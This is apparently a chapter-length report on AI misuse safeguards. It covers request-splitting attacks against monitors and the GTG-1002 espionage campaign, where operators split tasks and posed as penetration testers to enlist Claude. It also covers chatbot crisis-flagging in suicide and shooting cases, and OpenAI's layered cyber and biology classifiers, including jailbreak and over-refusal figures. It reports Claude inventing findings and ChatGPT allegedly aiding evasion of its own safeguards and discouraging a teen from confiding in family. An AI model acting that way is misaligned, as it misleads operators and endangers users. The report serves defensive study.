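In the experiments, an attacker that learned only from whether its requests passed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

### The test with 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues wrote 500 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity. They kept tasks that commercial models refused and that the attacker's own model could complete only with answers to separate requests. Software checked that the answers worked. The main test used the 91 tasks for which the researchers had enough "matched requests", meaning harmless requests for the same pieces.

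Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The researchers set the thresholds beforehand, using other tasks. The table shows the results for one attempt.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on words and characters | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100% | 0% |
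| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Judge with descriptions of the tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Judge with a record of pieces supplied | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece | 0% | 22.3% |

None of the ten policies, including the undefended baseline, was both effective and within the limits. On 11 held-out groups of tasks, when each attack was matched with the most requests from honest users for the same pieces, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 100% by the second. With fewer matched requests, one policy let only 40% succeed on the first attempt, but 84% succeeded within five.

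The table does not reliably show which realistic defence is best. Four of the judges read only the first 400 characters of a request, and the real question came after that point in almost all the matched requests. The version of TwinGate in the table also cut off some text. Several policies had thresholds so cautious that they blocked nothing.

The last row is stronger evidence because that policy made no mistakes about what a request provided. When the policy kept one record for all traffic, it stopped every attack but blocked 22.3% of matched requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests, but every attacker who used new accounts succeeded. A hypothetical defender that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

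The 1% limit on matched requests is also a choice. If one harmless request in 1,000 asks for a dangerous piece, blocking 22.3% of those means refusing about 0.02% of all harmless requests. A provider might accept that for a small set of very dangerous tasks, much as Anthropic accepted more false alarms with Claude Fable 5, but the same specialists would face repeated refusals. For tasks whose pieces are as common as cover letters, the provider would refuse far too many harmless requests.

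The study can't establish how common this is. The tasks were artificial, and no public data shows how real users divide harmless requests among accounts, so the researchers chose the division themselves.

### Defences outside the theorem

The theorem covers only decisions based on requests and the links the service can already see. A provider can do better if it obtains other evidence or makes attacks more expensive.

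Reliable identification would let a provider connect an attacker's accounts, but identity checks reduce privacy and make access harder. Payment requirements and limits on new accounts make it harder for an attacker to get new identities and to retry. Limiting retries matters because the theorem's most pessimistic results assume that an attacker can retry many times.

A provider can also control how people use the answers by restricting an AI agent to an environment where the provider can limit which systems the agent reaches and record what it does. If agents on three accounts all connect to the same company's network, the shared target is evidence that the accounts are linked, even if their requests look unrelated. The provider has no such record when someone copies answers from a chatbot to a private computer.

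### The campaign Anthropic called GTG-1002

Attackers had already split up work this way before most of these experiments appeared. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and linked the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a programming tool in which Claude can run software and carry out long tasks. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

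The attackers built software that divided each intrusion into technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the agents didn't see the wider purpose. The software tracked progress and combined results across sessions, as the private computer does in the theoretical attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from gathering information to breaking in.

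The operators also falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing their clients' defences. The story was plausible because professional testers use many of the same tools and ask for much the same help. The report calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part, while Anthropic's shorter announcement gives equal prominence to the division of the attack into small tasks. It is therefore unclear how far the attack would have got if the operators had only split up the tasks.

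According to the full report, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced a rate of thousands per second and corrected it the next day. A rate of several requests per second is a useful sign that software is in control, but legitimate automated work can be just as fast, and attackers can slow down.

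Brown and colleagues write in their paper on distributed agent attacks that Anthropic found the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic doesn't say this in its report, or name the system that first detected the activity. The case shows that a provider can detect a split attack, but it isn't evidence that any particular kind of cross-session monitoring works.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. In the report's examples, Claude took only one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. A ban after several days could protect later victims, but not organisations whose data the attackers had already copied.

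Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier and investigate operations spread over many sessions. It published no measurements of how much these changes helped. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to look for high-risk behaviour it had found.

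### What the report left undocumented

The report omits much of what outside investigators would need to check it. It does not name the victims or explain why Anthropic attributed the campaign to China. It also includes no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other organisations can use to look for the same attackers. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold some of this, such as protecting victims, but readers have to rely on its account.

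The most important omissions about split requests are the number of accounts, how the attackers divided tasks among them and when the campaign began. Without these details, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the attackers used accounts that were hard to link or ran many sessions from a few accounts. A per-user buffer might have worked well in the second case but badly in the first.

The 80–90% figure also measures the amount of work Claude did, not its quality. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

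Later cases suggest that the method was not unique to this group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals, had adopted the same method. It attributes this partly to publicly available software that organises the agents. These were Anthropic's most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

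In one of the later cases, criminals stole a company's keys for an AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests sent with a stolen key can appear to come from an established customer, so a rule that restricts new accounts may not stop them.

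## When a conversation signals danger to a person: the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases

People who are thinking about suicide or violence often describe it openly to a chatbot, which makes their messages easier to flag than those of the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign, who hid their purpose from Claude. Deciding how to respond to a flag is harder, because a refusal does little for someone who is in danger outside the conversation. OpenAI faces lawsuits over a teenager's suicide in California and a mass shooting in Canada, and in both cases its systems had reportedly raised flags well before anyone died.

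### The flags in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Tech Policy Press's summary of their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. His parents also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April.

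If these figures are accurate, detection was not the main weakness. A provider that ignored every score below 90% would still have had 23 warnings about one account, and a simple weekly count would have shown the increase. The scores measure confidence that a message concerns self-harm, not the probability that its writer is in immediate danger. A novelist or a counsellor might also collect many flags, but a person who read the messages could probably have told the difference.

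The family alleges that ChatGPT offered crisis resources only some of the time (Fortune, 2025), answered questions about methods, and helped Raine hide the signs of an earlier attempt. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* describes a chat excerpt in which it discouraged him from talking to his mother. In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before Raine's death, according to Ostrovsky (2025) in TIME. They now accuse the company of intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference.

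In a court filing that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. All Global News' *ChatGPT and Suicide* (2025) adds that OpenAI accused him of getting around its safety features.

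The two sides disagree about the cause of his death, but both could be right about the messages. ChatGPT could have referred him to help 100 times and given harmful answers in between. In that case, he needed a response that changed as the flags accumulated rather than the same referral each time. The flags would have been just as useful as warnings even if he had gotten around the model's refusals.

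In February 2026 a California judge coordinated the case with similar ones in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The judge now in charge approved the plaintiffs' legal leadership in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the families are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

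### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI has admitted to a general weakness that resembles part of the family's account, but has not conceded that it caused Raine's death. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same month as the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity.

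The next month, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would introduce parental controls and send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October, the company updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that the update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%.

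The Decoder reports that the share of suicide-related responses meeting OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%. For emotional dependence on the chatbot, the share rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI also claimed more than 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations, but the meaning of that figure depends on what the company counted. If 5% of conversations contained a failure, the result would be fairly good. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of failing, 64% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one failure.

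A user can also express suicidal thoughts in one chat and ask a seemingly ordinary question in another. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier conversations that suggested serious danger. A model trained for the task writes them, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time when they are relevant to a serious risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports how much safe responses improved on deliberately difficult internal tests after this and related changes:

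| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The first would leave far more people with a bad answer. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note about one conversation could make ChatGPT treat the user as dangerous in the next. In ordinary chats, people showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries, but that comparison doesn't measure how often the system wrongly suspects someone.

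### Distress without alarming words

Some harmful conversations contain little for a classifier to flag. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a long romantic role-play with a chatbot on Character.AI. When he hinted at suicide, the chatbot replied with affectionate words that no blocklist would contain.

The GAUGE system scores the chatbot's reply instead of the user's message, so it is strictly an output check. As the chatbot writes, GAUGE reads the probabilities that the chatbot's model assigns to words on a published list of emotional vocabulary. It averages them over the reply and compares the pattern with one learned from dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful. A reply can score high because despairing words were likely at many points, even if none of them appeared. The model calculates these probabilities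 anyway, so GAUGE adds only 2–3% to the running time.

Park and colleagues tested it on dialogues in which the harm depended mostly on context:

| System | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GAUGE, average over the reply | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| HateBERT, a detector of abusive language | 0.51 | 0.63 |

GAUGE did best, but its AUROC of 0.67 is closer to chance (0.5) than to a perfect score (1.0). Its F1 score is weak evidence, because HateBERT's was almost as high with an AUROC no better than chance. GAUGE was also trained on other dialogues from the same collection. On a separate set of 299 requests unsuitable for children, GAUGE missed 18 and Llama Guard 3 missed 291. Judging this difference requires the false positive rate at the same threshold.

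The researchers warn that GAUGE might score sympathetic replies as harmful, because a reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" contains words associated with despair. Blocking such replies could make a chatbot colder towards the people who most need support. GAUGE's word list also lacks much of the slang and all of the emojis that teenagers use.

### From a flag to another person

Raine's case shows why a provider may need to involve someone outside the conversation. When a classifier detects possible danger, the mildest response is for ChatGPT to change its reply. OpenAI trains it to respond supportively and suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Signs of danger in earlier messages or in a safety summary can make it more cautious. The published steps that go further than changing the reply are different for suicide and violence.

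| | Possible suicide or self-harm | Possible violence against others |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the case | Specially trained staff, before OpenAI notifies a trusted contact | A small team trained on OpenAI's rules |
| Whom OpenAI may tell | A trusted contact, or a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's | Police, if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm |

In August 2025, OpenAI described human review only for threats to others. It did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This left a large gap in its response to self-harm, which went no further than suggesting a hotline. The trusted contact partly fills that gap.

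OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be in serious danger of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. Staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message, without details of the conversation, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

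A mistaken message to a friend does much less harm than a mistaken police visit, so reviewers can reasonably contact a friend on weaker evidence. The warning also gives the user a chance to contact the friend first. But the system can't help people who never enrolled, and those with nobody to name may be at particular risk. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature is not an emergency service.

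Review also takes many people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If software referred one in 100,000 of them each week, reviewers would receive about 9,000 cases a week, or 54 an hour. At 15 minutes per case, OpenAI would need about 14 reviewers on duty at all times, who together could read the languages used in the conversations. A threshold that referred ten times as many people would require ten times as many reviewers.

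For teenagers, OpenAI relies on alerts to parents, which work only if a parent has linked an account. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that 23 days before he died in April 2026, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that the company had the technical means to intervene. Their lawsuit is among the 33 in San Francisco.

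### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,000 in British Columbia, and then committed suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. Automated tools and human investigators had identified the account in June 2025, according to a company statement quoted in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*.

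The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided not to, according to the summary of that report in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Open AI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf*.

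OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral but concluded that the account did not meet its threshold at the time, which was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The risk had to be both imminent and credible. Someone who writes seriously about an attack but sets no date may present a credible risk that is not imminent, and the company would not refer that person under a rule like this one. The threshold does prevent referrals of the many people who write about violence for fiction or out of anger, most of whom will never attack anyone.

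The shooter also evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police announced the shooter's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. A ban without a referral can make matters worse if the person continues under another account, because the provider loses the history that made the first one look dangerous.

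CityNews describes evidence from elsewhere, including a Roblox game that simulated a shooting spree and posts about an interest in mass shooters. A company usually sees only what people do on its own service, but the police can combine reports from several. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, because they would still have had to find grounds to act and then choose the right action.

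After the shooting, OpenAI gave information to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It also promised the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting banned users who return, focus more on the highest-risk offenders and give Canadian police a direct contact. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, wrote that it would strengthen its procedures for calling the police when conversations reach "an imminent and credible risk". The risk must still be imminent under that wording, so the effect will depend on how reviewers interpret "imminent".

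In September 2026, an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations and reported that ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). If the report is right, the shooter's case also involved evasion, and the ban came too late or covered too little to stop it. British Columbia sued OpenAI the same month for failing to warn the police. OpenAI is also challenging a separate order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

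### The Florida referral

In the same month, a referral by Anthropic led to an arrest. On 26 September, a woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and a human reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home.

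The Florida woman told investigators she used Claude as a diary and reportedly denied planning an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September, and no court has ruled on it yet. Florida's law covers threats sent or posted "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A paper diary kept in a drawer would probably not qualify, but a chatbot conversation might if its user should expect the provider's staff to read it. In that case, monitoring conversations for threats would also help make those threats criminal.

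The evidence may still have justified the call. A named target and a new gun are more specific than a violent story, and a reviewer who waited for proof might have waited until an attack. The case is useful mainly as a contrast with Tumbler Ridge. Reviewers at both companies read alarming text and could not interview the person who wrote it, but they made opposite decisions.

Other referrals have had varied results. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes three:

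| Conversation | Who told the police | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude user in San Antonio asked about shooting at a school, August 2026 | The FBI | Arrest on a felony charge |
| Claude user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, August 2026 | Anthropic | No arrest or charge |
| ChatGPT user in Florida wrote about killing his former girlfriend, March 2026 | OpenAI, through the FBI | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |

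These cases became news, so they don't indicate how often referrals are right. Anthropic publishes a count of the emergency requests it receives from law enforcement, which was zero in the second half of 2025, but the count excludes referrals the company makes itself. Nobody outside the company can estimate how often those referrals are right without knowing how many it made and what came of them.

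### Arguments about referral

OpenAI defends a high threshold for reporting users on the grounds that unannounced police visits can distress people and that reporting raises privacy concerns. A visit can also become dangerous if the officers expect an armed attacker. If the reviewer has misread a joke, a story or a private outburst, the user may face arrest and legal costs over something they never meant anyone to see. Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosures to prevent serious harm to people or property, a broader standard than the one in its report on government requests, which refers to danger of death or serious injury. Users may not know which standard a reviewer will apply.

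Privacy is a weaker objection to reporting a conversation when someone else's life is in danger, because the possible victim has no say in the decision and no way to know about the threat. That may explain why OpenAI reported threats against others but not self-harm. Police involvement with a suicidal user intrudes on the person it is meant to protect, who may prefer help from a friend or a crisis worker.

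Fear of referral could also lead people to keep violent or suicidal thoughts to themselves instead of telling a chatbot, or to move to a model running on their own computer, where nobody will suggest a hotline or notice a pattern. This effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. A clear public rule that sadness, anger and fiction will not lead to a police referral might reduce it, and the trusted contact lets people choose in advance who will hear about a crisis.

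The law on whether an AI company must warn or protect potential victims is unsettled. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, psychotherapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient and can ask questions, a reviewer at an AI company often has only the text and must identify dangerous users among a vast number of people.

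### California's law and the eight states' lawsuits

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, sets some minimum duties for operators of companion chatbots, AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. They must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

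From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not require human review, a message to a relative or a call to the police. The referral count may also be a poor measure of safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which would have looked like diligence in such a report.

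Other states are relying on general consumer law. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight suits are separate, though often described as one, and share the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026).

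The states' central legal claim is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). To win on that claim, the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. This could help the states if OpenAI's advertising implied otherwise, or help OpenAI if the admission counts as fair warning.

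Arizona's attorney general also blames "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails", in a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). If she is right, better classifiers would address only part of the problem, because the main model would keep encouraging the user between flags. The states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Some also want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, an OpenAI spokesman responds that no system is perfect and the company will keep improving protections such as parental controls and break reminders.

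## How layers are combined: OpenAI's cyber and biology safeguards up to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's most elaborate safeguards address biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They combine trained refusals, classifiers, account penalties and identity checks. OpenAI describes them in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

### The biology safeguards of 2025

OpenAI built the first version of these safeguards in 2025 for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. AISI began red-teaming the safeguards that May, according to OpenAI. A fast classifier first checked whether a conversation was about a sensitive area of biology. If it was, a slower language model reasoned about the content and could block the answer. OpenAI also reviewed accounts that raised repeated concerns and could ban them.

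Suppose a student asks why the cells in a laboratory culture keep dying. Because the conversation concerns laboratory biology, the topic classifier sends it to the second, slower model. That model checks the answer against a detailed list of threats and lets it through because it fits none of the dangerous categories. Most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so the second model checks only a small share of the traffic. A topic is also easier to recognise than a purpose, and softening the wording of a request usually doesn't change its topic.

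OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past its safeguards than about persistent probing. It assumes that someone trying to make a weapon would need help with their specific problems at many steps, so frequent refusals and the risk of a ban would slow them down. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks for much the same reason.

### Cyber safeguards and activation classifiers

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. In March it extended the new cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

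Cybersecurity is harder to divide by topic because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. OpenAI lets ordinary users learn about security, debug programs and look for flaws in code when a person directs the work. It blocks users outside its vetted programmes from running large automated searches for flaws or developing exploit chains. The rule therefore depends on the scale of the work and how much the model does alone.

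GPT-5.6 followed in mid-2026 in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probes do. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops showing text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. A false alarm at the first step therefore delays the response instead of blocking it. OpenAI applies this system only to higher-risk uses. It has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

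The older two-stage monitor still covers every conversation. Any of several topic classifiers can now refer a conversation to the second stage, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the second check misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both.

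The effect on harmless requests depends on how the provider combines the checks. The table assumes that each check also flags 1% of harmless requests. In the "overlapping" columns, the second check misses half of the harmful requests that the first one missed and flags half of the harmless requests that the first one flagged.

| Rule for refusing | Harmful requests missed, independent errors | Overlapping errors | Harmless requests refused, independent errors | Overlapping errors |
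|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either check can refuse | 1% | 5% | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Both checks must agree | 19% | 15% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

If a system refuses a request when either of two checks flags it, the combined false positive rate is nearly the sum of the two checks' rates. Requiring both checks to flag the request reduces false positives sharply but lets more attacks through, because an attacker needs to fool only one check.

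In OpenAI's system, either the main model or the monitor can refuse by itself, but the monitor blocks a conversation only if both its topic classifier and its reasoning model flag it. An attacker therefore has to get past the main model and just one of the monitor's two stages. Visible refusals make this easier, because the attacker can use them to check whether a change got past one layer before working on the next.

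OpenAI trains the main model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two make different mistakes. Separate training may not be enough, because the guard models in Karne's experiment came from other companies and still mostly caught requests that the main model already refused.

### How much the checks on GPT-5.6 overlap

OpenAI published the recall of GPT-5.6's monitor, which concerns the classifiers and not the main model's refusals:

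| What the monitor read | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The test was deliberately hard. It combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of rarer behaviour.

If all three rows cover the same cases and "overall" means caught at either point, the two checks often miss the same harmful cases. If their errors were independent, the biology monitor would have missed 1.3% of harmful cases (12.3% × 10.3%) and the cyber monitor 5.1% (25.1% × 20.2%). They actually missed 5.2% and 19.4%. In cybersecurity, the check on the answer missed about 77% of the cases that the check on the prompt had missed, and checking the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by less than one percentage point, though it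 may still stop some requests earlier.

This is likely because the same kind of model applies the same policy to both prompts and answers, so a case that looks acceptable in the prompt also looks acceptable in the answer. OpenAI gives no false positive rate for this test, so nobody outside the company can calculate the monitor's precision.

OpenAI also tested Sol and its safeguards together. It used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the disguises that lowered Claude's accuracy in Anthropic's tests. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After further fixes it succeeded on none, though that result applies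 only to this attack.

### Astra's refusals

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measures the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in normal service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for other subjects too:

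| Jailbreak prompts refused by the model alone | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models. Those models were bound to do badly, and prompts written to break Astra would probably lower its score. Astra might also only have memorised the attacks in its training. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

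Because a real attacker can try again, OpenAI ran a separate test in which attackers adapted to Astra's answers over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

On cybersecurity conversations from ordinary use, however, Astra's average safety score was 0.970 out of 1, slightly below Sol's 0.983. Evidently, resistance to jailbreaks can improve while judgment on ordinary requests gets worse.

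The refusals also became somewhat less accurate on harmless biology. In OpenAI's test of the model alone, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice Sol's 1.1%. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a larger difference when it tested a version with safeguards:

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused that SecureBio thought the system should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
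| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |

Astra's safeguards missed about half as many of the harmful requests but refused almost five times as many harmless ones. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals. In its earlier test of Sol, it also noted that the answers Sol gave varied in risk, so the remaining 17.1% were not all dangerous.

Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying attack had to get help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then judged its severity partly by how much of the model's ability it preserved. The result is hard to compare with the one for GPT-5.6, where testers first had to get forbidden output on several examples and OpenAI then tried the attack on longer tasks. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits,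 and the company added defences against them before continuing its tests.

### Higher-risk accounts

OpenAI treats an account differently depending on its history. When an account reaches a certain level of risk, software reviews it more closely, and sometimes an employee does too. OpenAI may then increase its monitoring of the account, block more of its requests, remove its access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend it. It may also invite the user to apply for a vetted programme.

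OpenAI also trained Astra itself to follow a second, stricter set of limits, which the company switches on for accounts it considers higher risk. Under the stricter cyber limits, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence, including many it would normally answer. The monitors for these users also assess requests using context from several conversations, including earlier requests.

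Base rates help justify this. In the first section's example, where one message in 10,000 was harmful, only 9% of the classifier's flags were correct. With the same classifier and a group of accounts where one message in 100 was harmful, about 91% would be. OpenAI could therefore act on weaker evidence in such a group without increasing the share of its flags that are wrong.

Mistakes can compound. A security tester whose legitimate work raises several flags may be placed in the higher-risk group, where the model refuses more requests and monitors check more content. A reviewer could then mistake the extra refusals for evidence of bad intentions.

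OpenAI recognises that users can combine permitted steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". It doesn't say how much conversation history its monitors cover, and the monitors can't combine conversations from accounts that OpenAI cannot link.

### Fuller access for vetted defenders

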